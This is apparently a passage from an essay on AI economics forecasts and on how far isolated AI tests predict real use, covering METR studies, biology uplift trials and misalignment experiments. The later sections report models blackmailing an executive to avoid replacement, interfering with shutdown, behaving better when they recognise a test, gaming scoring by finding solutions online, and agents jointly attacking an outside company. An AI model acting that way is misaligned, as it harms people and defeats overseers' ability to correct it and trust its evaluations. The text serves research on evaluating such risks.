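0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6% of cases. This assumes that the ten are independent, and they probably aren't, since a state that protects property well is also likely to be good at protecting people from manipulation. The figure is also the chance that all ten assumptions are true, which is different from the chance that the conclusion is true. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and each wrong assumption reverses it, two mistakes cancel out, and the analysis gives the right answer about half the time. That is no better than a coin toss, so his warning stands, but it is a long way from 0.6%.

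### What happens to comparative advantage

Kulveit's best example concerns a reassuring argument economists often make about jobs. David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. By the same reasoning, people should still find work when AI is better at every job, because AI will concentrate on what it does best.

Suppose an AI system can make 100 units of good A or 10 units of good B in an hour, while a person can make 1 unit of either. Good A sells for $1 a unit, and AI hours are limited. When the AI spends an hour on B, it makes 10 units but gives up $100 worth of A, so each unit of B costs $10. Anyone who buys B from the person for less than $10 saves money. The person can therefore earn up to $10 an hour from B, although the AI makes it ten times as fast.

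Now suppose that anyone can start another copy of the AI for $1 an hour. Nobody has to give up any A to get more B, because a new copy will make 10 units of B for $1. The person can therefore earn at most $0.10 an hour, the cost of one unit. Ricardo's principle still holds, but it is no longer a reason to expect decent wages. Kulveit objects that some economists use the principle to predict that human work will stay valuable while also treating AI as capital that anyone can copy. He thinks wages could fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage without contradicting the principle.

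But once copies cost $1 an hour, competition will also push the price of A down to one cent, so the person's $0.10 still buys 10 units of A, as $10 did before. He is worse off only when he pays for things that AI hasn't made cheaper, which could well include the land he lives on. Whether he can live on his wages therefore depends on what else is scarce and who owns it, which neither version of the example includes.

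Restrepo reaches the same $0.10 wage in a different way, by valuing the compute that the person saves. He argues that full specialisation can't last once compute is abundant. If AI did only some of the bottleneck work and people did the rest, the human part would hold back growth, so AI would have to do that part too. In the example, AI makes both goods and people are paid according to AI's costs.

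Kulveit adds that even $0.10 may be too high, because it leaves out the other costs of employing someone. If a person slows down a factory that runs at machine speed, and the delay costs $0.20 an hour, he wouldn't be worth employing even without pay. One commenter offered exceptions, such as artists who prefer to draw from live models although photographs have been available for well over a century. Other people might insist that humans hold positions of great authority. Such preferences could keep some wages high, but we can't use comparative advantage to predict how strong they will be.

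### Which conclusions survive

One commenter was disappointed that Kulveit didn't show a model whose conclusion fails once the missing factors are included. The commenter pointed out that forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking share of income for labour don't obviously depend on who consumes, or on whether AI can change what people want.

This seems right about labour's share. Even if AI systems own some of the capital, the share of total income that people earn from work still keeps falling. It also seems mostly right about growth, unless the breakdown of property rights led to something like a war that destroyed the machines.

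Kulveit answered that he had wanted to criticise a way of thinking, and that taking apart individual papers was relatively easy. He did say that the central assumptions in his two examples are mostly unstated, and he put the chance that they hold at about one in a thousand for Acemoglu and one in a hundred for Trammell. He didn't explain in that exchange how he arrived at these figures.

The commenter thought the detailed objections to Trammell came down to two: AI might be misaligned, or the institutions of law, democracy and markets might break down. The commenter agreed that Trammell should say he assumes neither will happen, but thought he needn't list ten assumptions.

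Kulveit replied that this leaves out the question of whom the AI is aligned with. He imagined a wealthy philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science. AI systems run it, because people would be less reliable at keeping to its mission. The foundation owns whatever it discovers, reinvests the income, and keeps operating even if the philanthropist changes his mind. The AI does what it was set up to do, so most people wouldn't call it misaligned, yet no human receives or controls the money.

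Trammell and Patel's reasoning that the most patient investor ends up with nearly everything is still correct, but that investor needn't be a person. The thrifty family spent 2% of its wealth a year, while the foundation pays nothing to anyone and grows by the full 10%. If the foundation starts with the same wealth as each family, after 100 years it is more than six times as rich as the thrifty family and about 270 times as rich as the other.

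A tax on capital could reach the foundation as easily as the families, if some government is still able and willing to collect it. An economist can probably leave governments out of the model when forecasting labour's share of income, but not when recommending a global tax, which will work only if governments still act on the public's behalf once they no longer depend on people's wages.

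## Do results from isolated AI tests hold in real use?

Nobody can yet compare an economic model of very advanced AI with the economy it describes. Researchers can more easily check the external validity of tests on today's AI systems, because they can give the same systems more realistic work and see whether the results agree.

Tests can make AI systems look better than they would be in real use, which is the usual worry, but they can also make them look worse. A test sets a clear task and comes with a way of marking it, and much real work has neither. But a test may also allow only one attempt, whereas a real user can point out a mistake and ask again, connect the system to better tools, or try a different system. So we need to know which of a test's artificial features changed the result, and in which direction, not just that the test was artificial.

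### Messy tasks

METR's time horizon, which many forecasters of AI progress rely on, comes from isolated tests. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, ran AI systems on 170 tasks and timed skilled people on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the file of a given type from a list of four, take a person a few seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Horizons for 80% success were about a fifth as long.

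A computer program scores every task in METR's tests. None of the tasks involves dealing with other AI agents, very few penalise a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the AI system changes it. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critic cites these differences from real use and warns that people risk reading too much into even the 80% figures.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much such differences matter. They listed 16 features that make real work messy, such as a limited resource, a changing environment or a mistake that nobody can undo. Two contractors and a researcher labelled the longer tasks, and each task scored one point for every feature it had. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

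For tasks of a given length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. If that held for messier tasks too, going from an average task to one that scores 9 would lower the success rate by 47 percentage points, for example from 50% to 3%. At a score of 15 the success rate would be below zero, so the relationship must stop being linear somewhere beyond the tasks tested.

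However, messiness didn't seem to slow progress. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both messier and tidier tasks. This matters a lot for forecasts. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, an AI system's horizon grows from 39 minutes to about 166 hours, roughly a month of work. That requires eight doublings, which take 4.8 years at 218 days each. If the horizon on realistic tasks is half as long, the system needs one more doubling and gets there 0.6 years later. Even a horizon one-tenth as long would delay it by two years. But if each doubling takes twice as long on realistic tasks, the delay is 4.8 years.

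Someone who favours isolated tests can therefore admit that METR's tasks are too tidy and still roughly trust the forecast, as long as AI improves equally fast on realistic work. The evidence for that is encouraging but limited, because even the messier tasks in the comparison were fairly tidy and so provide little evidence about progress on a task that scores 12 for messiness. Kwa and colleagues also chose features they expected models of the time to struggle with, so the scores may be a poorer guide to much older or newer models.

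The study also used a few real problems from METR's own code. Contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI models' results fit the contractors' times much better than the staff's. One problem, adding simple comments to ten files, took a staff member less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. Three AI models failed to solve it in about 30 attempts. The time horizon therefore measures an AI system against a skilled newcomer, so a company that applies it to the hours of its own experienced staff will expect too much of the system.

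### Code that passes its tests

Automatic marking is the easiest of these artificial features to study, since people can mark the same work by hand. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which took the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote code that passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found that none was ready to use.

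Four of those 15 had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the whole job took.

A defender of automatic marking can say that it worked as intended. The model's time horizon was about an hour, so a 38% success rate on slightly longer jobs is close to what you would expect from the isolated tests. A critic can say that a project can't use code in that state. The two have different target systems, since the defender wants to know whether the model can write working code and the critic wants to know whether it can finish a job. Both should be cautious about the numbers, which come from a small sample and from projects with unusually high standards.

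METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them.

The reviewers would also have accepted only 68% of 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score, so a model whose work the reviewers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower than with automatic marking, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points, and METR would have blamed the models for some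 rejections that good human work also receives.

Automatic marking can also be too strict, but METR found little sign of this. The reviewers checked some solutions that had failed the automatic tests, across 27 problems, and found acceptable ones for only one problem.

The 2026 comparison also gives forecasters reason to worry about the trend. Scores from human reviewers rose by 9.6 points a year less than scores from automatic marking. But when METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. That is consistent with no difference or a large one in either direction.

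METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model was from 2025. Still, the gap makes it less surprising that AI has increased coding activity much more than software releases, and that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in an earlier METR experiment.

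### From virology questions to the laboratory

Misjudging how much AI helps with software usually wastes time and money. Whether a high test score means that AI gives real help matters more in biology, because the worry there is that AI could help someone with little training make a dangerous virus.

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question has several statements, and a correct answer must identify all the true ones. Random guessing succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. Human experts scored 21.1% on the questions without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Justen (2025) found in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on such questions.

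The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Touzet and colleagues similarly treat the score from any such test as an input to a model of risk, not as an estimate of the risk itself. To estimate the risk, an analyst also has to know what people can do with the AI's answers.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people using AI, but only on computer-based tasks. Novices were given eight sets of biology tasks, including the virology test, and up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The AI models often did better still on their own, so the novices seem not to have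 got as much out of them as they could have. The study was fairly small, with 57 participants, ten of whom answered all the question sets that didn't involve coding.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment from the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and were taught only safety and how to use AI. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

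Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Expert forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The table shows this for two possible effects on the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The last column is for someone who initially thought the effect in that row and no effect were equally likely, then learned only that the trial found no significant difference.

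| Effect of AI on the odds | Success rate with AI | Chance that the trial detects it | Belief in the effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles them | 12% | 36% | 40% |
| Triples them | 17% | 73% | 22% |

So anyone who thought beforehand that AI might double a novice's odds has little reason to change their mind. To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a doubling, but makes a fourfold increase unlikely. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

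More of the people with AI reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, where it often recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have noticed these mistakes, but a novice often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. People in both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

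These explanations suggest an interaction in the technical sense, meaning that how much AI helps depends on how much the user already knows. The trial can't show this directly because nearly all the participants were beginners. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that novices are the wrong people to study, because AI will help experts first and their misuse of it matters more. The objection is reasonable, but a trial with experts would need a different measure, because many of them could complete these tasks without AI.

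The laboratory trial also simplified real conditions. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project, all of which made success easier. But they couldn't ask anyone for help or work outside the sessions. The models were from mid-2025, and better ones have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading AI systems could do.

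Realistic studies are generally slow. The AI biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later. One of the trial's researchers writes in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that in-depth studies often don't fit into companies' release cycles. A company can test a new model on a set of questions within a day, so for most models those scores will be the only evidence available at launch.

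Even a good estimate of how much AI helps novices doesn't measure the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold effect. They evidently expected that other obstacles would make many of the extra attempts fail, or that few of the people helped would want to cause an outbreak.

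### Staged misbehaviour

Tests of misaligned behaviour are harder to interpret, because researchers want to know what an AI system would do as well as what it can do. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of a fictional business. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace it with another system. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

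Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to prevent the replacement, and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The result shows that a model can choose blackmail without being asked to, but not how often this would happen in practice, which also depends on how often a model faces a similar situation. If a model faces one in every ten million conversations, a 96% rate of blackmail means roughly one case per ten million conversations.

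In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, criticised studies of AI scheming and compared them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers reported striking anecdotes and tended to see human meaning in what the apes did. When one team looked closely at videos of a chimpanzee called Nim, they found that many of his signs copied his trainers'. The Institute's researchers see similar weaknesses in the scheming studies, including too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, and a habit of describing models as if they had human beliefs and desires. They don't claim that the risk is imaginary.

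Anthropic's study avoids some of these weaknesses. It counted results over many runs and included a control condition in which nobody threatened to replace the model and its goal didn't conflict with the company's plans. The models almost never misbehaved in that condition. However, control conditions can't rule out explanations that nobody has thought of.

In a shutdown experiment, Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would soon shut down. Some models, especially o3, sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when Palisade had told them to allow it. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

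Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected a simpler cause. Palisade had told the models to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but hadn't said which was more important. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade later tried more versions of the instructions, and some models still resisted, depending on the wording and where it appeared.

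This reanalysis is good evidence against a basic drive to survive, but it is less reassuring about whether systems will allow shutdown, because the argument for instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such a drive. People who want to keep real-world interactions in the analysis can add that users often write ambiguous instructions, so a system that allows shutdown only when the wording is perfect would still cause trouble in an ordinary office.

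Models can also recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. The model's statements may not have reflected what drove its behaviour, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

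A good test result is weaker evidence about real use if the model can often tell that it is being tested. As a made-up example, suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real. Researchers will then see misbehaviour in 2% of their tests, but users will see it in 10% of similar real situations. If the model recognises 98% of tests, researchers can learn about real use from only about two runs in every hundred.

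Recognising that a scenario is artificial could also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. A model that takes an obviously contrived story for fiction might behave badly because the plot seems to call for a villain. So researchers can't correct for this recognition just by raising their estimate of the danger.

Researchers can learn more by changing how strongly the model recognises the test and observing how its behaviour changes. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This helps to isolate the effect of recognition, although the suppression may also have changed something else in the model.

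### Many agents at once

Each of these tests involved a single AI system. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents being tested at OpenAI had acted together against an outside company's systems in July.

There had been some warning from single-agent tests. Kwa and colleagues had found that newer models were much better at cybersecurity exercises than older ones. METR's investigators thought that the agents in 2026 were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Earlier agents had also got round tests, though in ways far less serious than breaking into a company. In several runs of METR's 2025 comparison, the agent found the human solution to its problem on a public website, and METR had to discard those runs. METR warned at the time that developers who optimise for automatic scores might make such behaviour worse.

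The tests hadn't predicted that agents would cooperate. Kwa and colleagues listed the absence of other agents among the limitations of their tasks, but mainly because they expected that having to coordinate or compete with other agents would make a task harder. In 2026, the other agents made it easier to do something that nobody wanted.

A sound single-agent test could miss a rare behaviour that is likely to appear when many agents are running. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in a thousand would start an attack by itself. If researchers run the test 20 times, they have only a 2% chance of seeing an attack. If a company runs 1,000 agents, the chance that at least one of them starts an attack is 63%.

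So far the effect is only one of scale, and the researchers could have predicted it by running more tests. But agents that can communicate may also recruit one another. If each agent that joins persuades 0.5 others on average, a group started by one agent grows to about two. If each persuades two others, the group grows to 3, then 7, then 15, until no agents are left to recruit. Testing a single agent, however many times, cannot measure how many others it would persuade.

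People who favour isolation can reply that researchers could measure this in a controlled test with several agents. They could give the same task to one agent, then to groups of 10 and 100, and compare the proportion of agents that misbehave. If the proportion stays the same, a single-agent result is a good guide to how a large group will behave. If it rises with group size, the agents are influencing one another, which the researchers can check by repeating the test without communication between agents.
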